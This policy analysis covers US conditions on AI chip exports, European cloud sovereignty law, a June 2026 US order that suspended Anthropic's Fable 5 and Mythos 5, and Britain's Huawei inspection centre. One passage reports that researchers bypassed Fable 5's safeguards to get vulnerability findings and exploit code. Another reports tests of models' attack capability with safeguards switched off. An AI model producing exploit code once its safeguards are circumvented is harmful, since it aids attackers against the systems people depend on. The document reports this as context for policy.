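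By the summer of 2026 Pax Silica had produced few tangible results, according to Bean, who supports it. One result is a pilot project in Panama's ports to verify where shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals come from. Bean thinks the tracking could also help enforce export controls. The pilot covers only one country so far, but it might in time do more against smuggling than the declaration does.

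### The draft letter of August 2026

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other signatories also issued a joint statement on AI. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), its contents include light regulation, wider access to computing power and possible joint exports of AI technology with "trusted connectivity". Like the declaration, the statement contained no request to stay out of Chinese projects.

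China was building its own group. On 16 July, 29 governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Kazakhstan signed the agreement three weeks after signing the Pax Silica declaration.

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning signatories of the June statement that countries which also joined the Chinese group would lose their place in the American one. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and its description of a Pax Silica signature as "a commitment". Members would have access to shared investment opportunities. An American official argued that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to China's competing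 vision.

China responded that forcing countries to choose would hold back progress everywhere, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary.

There is no public confirmation that the State Department sent the letter. No recipient has published a reply, and no country is known to have left either group because of it. Governments could learn what Washington wanted from the leak alone, and in September RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as signalling that membership of both might not be possible. But Kazakhstan was still in both when RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* appeared on 22 October.

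Kazakhstan has much to lose if Washington carries out the threat. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and that the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its AI minister says a planned data-centre complex at Ekibastuz will hold 100,000 Nvidia chips and cost $10 billion. The country's best-known language models build on weights that Meta published. China supplies other parts of its AI systems.

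Work at Ekibastuz has continued since the leak. On 2 October Kazakh companies and a local arm of the American developer Firebird signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. Washington may be reluctant to punish a country whose minerals it needs, or it may be saving the threat for a later licence application. Either way, its leverage over Kazakhstan comes mainly from licences, because expulsion from a group with no binding benefits would do the country little harm by comparison.

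The letter's demand also differs from the one G42 accepted. G42 had to remove equipment that could give a Chinese supplier access to American technology. Joining WAICO does not put Chinese equipment in Kazakh data centres, so leaving it would not make Nvidia's chips any safer. Washington may have diplomatic reasons to want the Chinese group to fail, but protecting chips is not a convincing reason for this demand.

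### Egypt's two offers

Egypt has signed neither Pax Silica nor any known promise to avoid Huawei. When it invited bids for government AI data centres, Huawei offered to build them in 12 months with 2,008 Ascend chips, according to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026). The offer included 1,408 chips from the new Ascend 950 series for training models and 600 more for running them. The computing power would roughly match that of a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026) adds that the data centres were for military, surveillance and other government uses.

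In response, the State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo the following week.

Three companies signed agreements in Cairo on 8 September for an AI data centre with Nvidia technology (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). Vodafone's business arm will provide cloud services, Cassava Technologies will run the site, and Elsewedy Electric will build it. The centre will start with 20 megawatts, which could power up to about 10,000 modern AI chips if they used all of it. *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) links the project to US-China rivalry.

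Nobody has announced the result of the original tender, so it is not clear that Washington won. The Nvidia project is a commercial cloud, while Huawei's bid was for a state system. Egypt could still buy both, and might find it easier to get Chinese chips than American ones for surveillance. The case does show that a small Chinese bid was enough to draw the attention of senior American officials to a country outside Pax Silica.

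### Malaysia and the Ascend warning

In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national system based on Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. In September 2026, Malaysia was again leaning towards Huawei for a project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). The project is meant to give the country more control over national data, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026).

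Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C, which the 2025 American warning covers. Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* that no government had yet openly defied that warning, which applies American rules to a sale between two other countries. Nothing had been signed when the report appeared on 8 September, and no purchase is publicly known.

If Malaysia buys the chips, Washington will have to decide whether to enforce the warning. Penalties against a government project could drive Malaysia further towards China, and would endanger an important market for Nvidia and a major site for chip packaging. If Washington did nothing, other buyers would learn that they could ignore the warning.

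### Do the conditions protect technology or help Huawei?

The best argument for conditions is that Chinese companies do get access to restricted chips and computing power. Elcano describes smuggling through the UAE and Taiwan, and Chinese-owned data centres in Malaysia and Singapore that let Chinese companies use chips they could not import. According to *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record* (Linford, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied in 2025 that smuggling was happening but has since acknowledged reports of it under oath. Customer checks and regular inventories make both smuggling and the use of chips abroad harder, and chips that report their location might help too. Removing Chinese equipment from the buildings that house the chips closes off another means of access, which matters particularly if American companies keep model weights there.

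Washington weakened this case in December 2025 when it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Elaborate safeguards against leaks make little sense for a chip that China can buy directly, although the argument still holds for newer chips such as the GB300.

Critics reply that conditions drive buyers to Huawei. Elcano expects that countries left out of the American group will buy Chinese hardware and adapt their systems to it, which would make a later switch expensive. It distinguishes allies, who help build the supply chain, from clients, who can buy chips but would be supplied after allies in a shortage. That gives clients a reason to look for another supplier. Bean is much more favourable to Pax Silica but also warns that partners may choose less secure AI if they see no clear benefits.

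So far, Huawei has too few chips to take many of these customers, because American restrictions on chipmaking tools have held down its output for years. Its Egyptian bid offered the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia processors, while G42's licence of November 2025 alone covered up to 35,000. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only a couple of thousand chips, and not its best ones. It can perhaps supply a modest system for a country's ministries, but not yet enough chips for a large AI industry.

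In these cases, stricter terms did not consistently drive customers away. The UAE faced some of the strictest terms, yet its main AI company dropped Huawei. Malaysia generally needed no licence for Nvidia's chips after the diffusion rule ended, yet it has come closest to choosing Huawei. Two countries are weak evidence, especially since the UAE wanted far more chips than Malaysia did. But Malaysia's stated aim of controlling its own data suggests that some buyers worry less about American security terms than about depending on America at all. Washington's controls on some AI models in June 2026 gave them another reason to worry about that dependence.

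Conditions seem worthwhile when they concern the building that will house the chips and someone can check them. A buyer can understand why it may not connect Huawei switches to a cluster of American chips, and it gets something valuable in return. Demands about a country's phone networks or its membership of Chinese organisations protect the chips much less and give a government more reason to resist. They will also become harder to impose as Huawei's output grows. If Huawei could deliver 100,000 good chips a year to foreign buyers, a country in Kazakhstan's position could treat an American refusal as a delay rather than the end of its plans.

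## Why do allies also doubt American suppliers?

European governments and companies mostly use American cloud services. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to a Commission figure in Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports that the share held by EU-based providers fell from about 29% in 2017 to around 15% in 2022.

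European officials worry that the US government could use American suppliers to read their data or order them to stop serving a customer. These worries need different remedies, because encryption may stop an American agency from reading a file but can't stop an American company from closing an account.

### What American authorities can demand

The CLOUD Act of March 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors had a warrant for them, and Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply to data in Ireland. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016, and Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider of communications or computing services must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

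The Act applies to any such provider under the jurisdiction of American courts, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It can also apply to a European company that does enough business in the United States. If an American parent company can access its German subsidiary's files, storing them in Frankfurt doesn't protect them.

Under the CLOUD Act, prosecutors who want to read someone's emails must convince a judge that the emails probably contain evidence of a crime, though a subpoena is enough for records such as a subscriber's name. The Act does not permit bulk collection or oblige a company to be able to decrypt what it stores. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law, but the Act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU began negotiating one in 2019.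 Without an agreement, a provider has to hope that the judge gives weight to the foreign law.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act should worry a foreign ministry more, because it serves intelligence rather than criminal investigations. Since 2008 it has let American agencies collect the communications of their targets and compel American providers to help. Targets must be foreigners outside the United States, but they need not be suspected of anything. The agency only has to expect to obtain foreign intelligence, which can include information about another government's foreign policy. A secret court reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve individual targets, of whom there were about 290,000 in 2024. A provider can challenge an order in that court, but it can't tell the customer.

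An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022 gives Europeans some protection. It limits American surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets Europeans complain to a special review court. The EU relied on the order when it decided in 2023 that companies could send personal data to certified American firms. But a president can revoke an executive order without Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the board that oversees such surveillance, which left the board with too few members to take formal decisions.

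American law therefore gives Washington some of the power that critics see in Article 7 of China's intelligence law. American companies have a much better chance of defeating an unlawful order than Chinese companies do, because American courts are independent. But this does little to protect an allied ministry, since Section 702 permits spying on foreign governments. The best-documented operations involving suppliers, Crypto AG and the NSA's tampering with routers, were also American.

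### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give the American authorities data that French public bodies had placed with it without France's consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that this had never happened. He said Microsoft rejects requests without a sound legal basis and tries to send the authorities to the customer instead.

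This answer accurately described a law that was already seven years old. No executive of an American cloud company could honestly have given the guarantee, although critics of American clouds often quote the answer as a confession.

His assurance that it had never happened is harder to assess. Microsoft publishes figures on requests from the police and prosecutors, but it is allowed to report secret intelligence orders only in broad ranges. An executive in Paris would also have no reason to know about a classified order to the parent company in Washington State.

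### The court prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the person named. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

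Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the official under sanctions. Both versions can be true, since the prosecutor could have lost his account while the court kept its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft disconnected the account or the court's staff did so after talking to Microsoft.

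Who disconnected the account matters for Microsoft's reputation, but less for other customers, because either way an official in Europe lost his work email because of a decision in Washington. That August the United States also sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, who told Le Monde that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

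These sanctions hit individuals. In June 2026 an American order cut off every customer of two AI models at once.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

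Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave it no further details of the threat.

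Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including weaker models of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The administration maintains that Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

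Anthropic had an incentive to play down the flaw, but its claim is specific and other companies could test it. Lutnick's letters, as reported, contain no technical evidence against the claim. If Anthropic is right, the order denied China's spies very little that they could not get elsewhere.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use it. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so a power company in Ohio could get the model back before one in Denmark. Fable 5 remained restricted.

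Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. The approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to partners abroad.

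### The power that Commerce keeps

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that his department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Allies have no part in that arrangement and no right to advance warning.

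The department may not have had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions, one on emerging technologies essential to national security and one on military intelligence users in certain countries. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

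An American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lutnick has withdrawn the order, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

The government can also restrict a model without giving an order. That same month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal".

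The immediate damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. The same order a year after release would have been much more disruptive. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic wherever it sold the models.

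The government alarmed allies by imposing the controls without notice or published criteria, and by at first exempting nobody. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". A week before the controls ended, the EU and several of its members signed the Pax Silica declaration. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* that trusted partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed.

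Competitors used the shutdown to promote their own products. According to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats these releases as responses to the order. The advertising was a response, but Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready beforehand, because training a leading model takes much longer than a day. CEPA argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. This is plausible for some customers, but a few product launches don't show how many have switched.

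### France's certificate and the missing European one

France began protecting its government data from foreign law well before 2026. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a certificate called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet strict security requirements. Since March 2022, providers must also have their headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% individually or 39% together. A 2024 French law requires state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data from access by non-EU authorities when they use a commercial cloud.

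An American court has little power over a company that meets the ownership rules and does no business in the United States. But the rules cover the company that runs the cloud, not its technology suppliers. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, offers a service that runs on Google's software, and ANSSI certified it in December 2025. Google can't close a customer's account there, but the service depends on Google's security updates, which the US government could block.

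France tried to bring similar rules into a certificate for the whole EU. In 2019, the Commission asked ENISA to design the certificate. Later drafts reserved the highest level for providers with European headquarters and protection from foreign law. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and others objected that this would reduce choice and discriminate against American companies. A 2024 draft dropped these requirements, and France and European cloud companies objected. Seven years after the request, the certificate was still unfinished.

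The dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides wanted the certificate to measure different things. An American cloud can get top marks for technical security, and may well deserve them, even if a foreign government can give the provider orders. Because the certificate combined technical security with foreign control, neither side could accept the result.

### From a sovereignty scale to a draft law

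In October 2025 the Commission published a sovereignty scale for its own purchases, to use in a tender for cloud services worth up to €180 million. It rates a service from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full digital sovereignty) in eight areas, including ownership, legal exposure, supply chain and technology. A bidder must reach a minimum level in each area. The Commission then compares the bidders that pass using a weighted score across the eight areas.

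The weights are debatable. Supply chain counts for 20% and exposure to foreign law for only 10%, so a provider wholly exposed to foreign law could still score 90% with full marks elsewhere. Only the minimum levels prevent that, so they matter more than the score.

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed writing a scale of this kind into law. Its draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. The conditions below come from the draft's annex and from Inside Global Tech.

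| Level | Who may control the provider | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Equipment and customer data in the EU; no home law that requires early reporting of software flaws |
| 2 | Anyone | Staff in the EU as well; measures that prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption and obedience to foreign sanctions |
| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has approved | Staff who are EU citizens |
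| 4 | EU owners only | Control over all software and its further development |

Almost every cloud provider to the public sector would have to meet level 1. Member states would assess which activities in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence need a higher level.

American companies should have little trouble with level 1, since its rule on software flaws would mainly affect Chinese providers. Level 2 is much harder. A provider would have to show that its American owner can't make it apply sanctions like those against Khan, unless EU or national law accepts them. Carniaux's testimony suggests that a promise would not be enough. The provider would need an arrangement under which its owner could neither read the data nor shut down the service, even if ordered to.

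For level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country only if the country protects personal data adequately, keeps its market open to European cloud providers, and has no power to make cloud companies degrade or disrupt a service. The United States would probably fail the last condition, because its sanctions law gives the president that power. The Commission might still approve the United States to avoid a trade dispute.

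The draft expressly excludes hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia's accelerators. And a European cloud at any level that resold Fable 5 would have lost it in June along with everyone else, because the order applied to the model's developer. So the Act would protect a ministry's files and its own software much better than its access to the best AI models.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has critics on both sides. Several organisations, most of them from outside the EU, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, expects uncertainty to slow public bodies' move to the cloud until member states have finished their assessments. Irion (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the Act is more likely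 to preserve the status quo than to build up European suppliers. The small advantage it would give European technology in public tenders supports her view. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, and under the draft this criterion must not decide the award.

The Act was still a proposal in late November 2026. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies grow. The Parliament and the member states must both agree to it, and the governments that argued over the cloud certificate will have to settle the same dispute about ownership in a binding law.

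### Sovereign clouds from American companies

American companies have responded by selling sovereign clouds, services designed to keep data and operations under one jurisdiction's control. Amazon opened one in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. A German company runs it, its staff live in the EU, and Amazon says the cloud could keep working if disconnected from the rest of the world.

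Microsoft offers customers a service in which staff in Europe approve and monitor any remote access by engineers elsewhere. In April 2025 it also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running if it lost.

These arrangements reduce the risk from a careless administrator or an improvised order. They offer less protection against a lawful order to the parent company, because Amazon still owns the German company and writes its software. Microsoft's promise to sue appears sincere, but a lawsuit takes time. Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same evening, as it had to. A court would have had to suspend such an order within hours to prevent an interruption.

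A sovereign cloud can also have a European owner that licenses American technology. S3NS works this way, as does Bleu, a company that Orange and Capgemini set up to offer Microsoft's services in France. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, plans to do the same for German public bodies. This arrangement protects better against orders to close an account or hand over data, because the licensor doesn't run the service. But it costs more than an ordinary cloud, new features arrive later, and the operator still needs American updates. The extra cost seems worth paying for data that an American agency might want, but not for a public library's catalogue.

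### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

No certificate can guarantee access to a leading AI model, and few countries can build one. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such models. A single cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and one leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They conclude that other countries should stop trying to match the leaders and instead prepare to lose access. Their strategy has several layers:

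- **Guarantees:** governments negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.
- **Several suppliers:** important users contract with at least two independent companies, preferably from different producing countries.
- **A local fallback:** they also store an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and keep enough machines at home to run it.
- **Pooling and people:** small countries share computing centres and train staff who can test and operate models.
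- **Basic security:** governments keep paying for software updates and access controls, which still stop most attacks.

A guarantee of consultation would have helped in June 2026, because Lutnick's order caught even Anthropic by surprise. But an American president who believes that a model endangers national security will probably set such a guarantee aside. Woodward and Rogoyski's own comparison with satellite navigation supports this doubt. Europe built its Galileo system despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it never fully trusted assurances about GPS. They suggest backing up the guarantees with Europe's own leverage, such as the Dutch company ASML's lead in chipmaking machines. This leverage might make Washington hesitate, though using it would also hurt European chip buyers.

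Allied governments that follow the advice to use several suppliers have little choice of country. The only producing countries are the United States and China, and many allied governments exclude Chinese suppliers from sensitive work. Using two American suppliers protects against one company's bankruptcy or technical failure, but less well against restrictions by the US government, which restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI that June.

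The local fallback is the most reliable option because nobody can recall weights that a ministry has already stored on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national facility at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The fallback works even with Chinese weights, although the model may have learned harmful behaviour in training. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told American security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

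Such a fallback would be weaker than the model it replaced, at least for cyber defence. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave leading models 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. The best closed models gained full control of the program in about 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at the time, did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Open-weight models have also improved since then.

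Running a fallback also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 accelerators working together, which would almost certainly come from an American or a Chinese designer. A ministry that already owned the accelerators could keep using them during a dispute, but it might have trouble replacing them.

Pooling would lower the cost for small countries without making them independent. The EU plans four or five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 processors, all imported. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that about 70% of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners were American.

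### The case for staying with American suppliers

The best reason to stay with American suppliers is the capability of their models. All 50 of the top-ranked AI models in the think tank's index came from the United States or China, so an ally that excludes both countries would use clearly worse tools every day to avoid an interruption that might never come. The harm could be greatest in security. A hospital that uses last year's models to defend against attackers with the best ones may be less safe than if it had accepted the risk of losing access for three weeks.

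Leaving American suppliers would also be expensive. The EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to a Commission strategy quoted by Inside Global Tech. Customers would have to rewrite software built for Amazon's or Microsoft's systems and retrain their staff. Replacing simple products can save money. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which is moving its offices from Microsoft to open-source software, said in late 2025 that it would save more than €15 million a year in licence fees after a one-off investment of about €9 million. But word processors and email are the easiest products to replace, and Europe has no comparable substitute for the largest AI clouds.

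American cloud companies also have security teams that few governments could afford, and they see attacks on customers all over the world. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government moved much of its data to American companies' data centres abroad. Early in the war, a Russian missile hit one of the government's own data centres. But American companies can't stop every attack, and in 2023 Chinese hackers stole American officials' emails from Microsoft.

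Local control can fail badly as well. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed a storage system that about 125,000 officials used. The system held 858 terabytes of their files and had no backup. No foreign power was involved, and a copy in an American company's cloud would have saved the files.

Most public services should probably keep their American supplier, hold a backup elsewhere and practise switching to it. The argument for a European-owned supplier is much stronger when the data, such as diplomatic files, would be a natural target of US surveillance under Section 702, or when a day's interruption could lead to deaths.

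## Can technical safeguards take the place of exclusion?

Technical safeguards can stop an untrusted supplier from reading much of its customers' data, but they help much less if the supplier breaks its equipment or stops maintaining it. Britain and Australia, members of the same intelligence alliance, disagreed about whether safeguards were enough when considering the same supplier for the same kind of network.

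### Britain and Australia on 5G

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) breaks into foreign networks and also advises on protecting Australian ones. Before Australia kept Huawei out of 5G in 2018, ASD tried to design safeguards that would let operators use high-risk suppliers. A member of the ASD team recalled in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020) that the team wrote pages of measures but could not find a set that would keep out a capable state working through its own supplier. The team also considered what it could do if it had legal power over a 5G supplier. It concluded that "we could be awesome, no one would know", and that by the time anyone found out, operators would have spent too many billions to turn back.

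Operators had previously confined high-risk suppliers to the edge of the network, away from the most sensitive functions in the core. In *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*, Burgess (2018), then head of ASD, argued that the distinction between core and edge "collapses" in 5G, so that a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it. In older networks, the core runs on its own machines in a few guarded buildings, but in a mature 5G network, core functions are software that can run on servers almost anywhere. Some of them have to run close to the masts because a self-driving car, for example, can't wait for a response from a distant city.

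Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it could manage the risk. In January 2020 it advised operators to limit their use of equipment from high-risk suppliers, including through the 35% cap, and to use it only under a plan the agency had designed for that supplier, which in Huawei's case relied on inspection (NCSC, 2020).

Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, had made the case in Brussels a year earlier. Tech Monitor (2019) reported that his agency had handled about 1,200 significant incidents, and that suppliers' country of origin was not among the main concerns in how the attackers worked. Russia had attacked British telecoms networks that, as far as he knew, contained no Russian equipment. Martin also warned that a market with very few suppliers would be bad for security, wherever they came from. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that a dominant company has little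 incentive to take security seriously and becomes the best target for the strongest attackers.

A British parliamentary inquiry had heard that geography would keep the core separate in Britain, but the Australian official answered that 5G gets its speed and savings from moving functions around the network, whatever the size of the country. He also asked which part of a network anyone would want to expose to a riskier supplier for the sake of diversity, and whether the 35% cap was an admission that safeguards might not work. The last point is only partly fair, because a cap also limits how much of the network fails if the supplier withdraws.

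Much of the dispute about the core was about timing. The Australian official concedes that many networks sold as 5G only add better radios at the edge, and in those the core can stay separate. *Edge vs. Core*, a paper by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the distinction as "increasingly less pronounced", which is a weaker claim than saying it has collapsed. An operator can also keep sensitive functions away from the masts and accept slower responses. Britain's limits were therefore workable in 2020, but they would have become harder to keep as operators built the kind of network Australia was planning for.

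The Salt Typhoon hackers later got into large American carriers through publicly known flaws, which weakens another Australian argument, that hacking had become so difficult that access through a supplier would greatly help attackers. Martin's figure is not strong evidence either, because it includes only attacks that his agency noticed, and an attack with a supplier's help would be among the hardest to notice. The best Australian argument is that whoever controls the radio equipment can sabotage communications by cutting them off, which encryption doesn't prevent. The official acknowledges that this was already true of 4G.

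### Ten years of inspecting Huawei

Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) has had the longest public test of any safeguard against a high-risk supplier. It opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the NCSC decided which products it examined. Its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. An oversight board, chaired by the NCSC's head with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre every year. Outside auditors checked that Huawei's headquarters did not interfere.

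The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Inspectors read Huawei's source code, tested equipment on copies of operators' networks, and told the operators what they found.

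Reading source code helps only if the equipment runs that code. To check this, inspectors build the product from the source themselves and compare the result with the software Huawei ships. The two don't have to be identical, but someone must be able to explain every difference.

For years Huawei's build process made this comparison nearly impossible. The computers that built its software contained leftovers from earlier builds, components with the same version number differed, and some compilers could produce different output from the same source. By early 2019 the centre had managed a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version. The board therefore had no assurance that the inspectors were reading the code that ran in British networks.

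In 2018 the inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, including default passwords, weak cryptography and errors that would let an outsider crash a device. Many products used an old operating system that did not separate programs from one another, so a flaw in one program exposed all the others. When Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, the board replied that this was only a proposed budget for unspecified activities.

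The board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) judged that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". By July 2018 the board could give "only limited assurance" that they had been, and it repeated that finding in 2019. That assurance covered only equipment already in British networks, whose defects the centre knew fairly well. The board expected products new to Britain to be harder to manage.

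The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It blamed poor engineering, which many kinds of attacker could exploit. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went much further, claiming that the 2019 report had confirmed that Huawei's equipment has no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). But the NCSC was judging only the defects that the centre had found, and it could not rule out a backdoor in software that inspectors had been unable to match to its source.

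The NCSC saw these discoveries as a sign that its approach was working, while the Australian official cited the same report as proof that it was not. The centre was good at finding ordinary flaws, and it gave British operators detailed knowledge of Huawei's weaknesses. But it could not show that Huawei's products were free of state backdoors. Matching the code would not have settled that either, because the customer is always "one update away from being owned", as The Strategist puts it.

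Huawei improved on some points. In 2020 it supplied source code for eight builds that inspectors could match to the products, and promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain from that December. It also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). But the board saw no overall improvement in software quality. The next annual report went unpublished for nearly two years, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, so it is hard to tell whether Huawei kept its promise.

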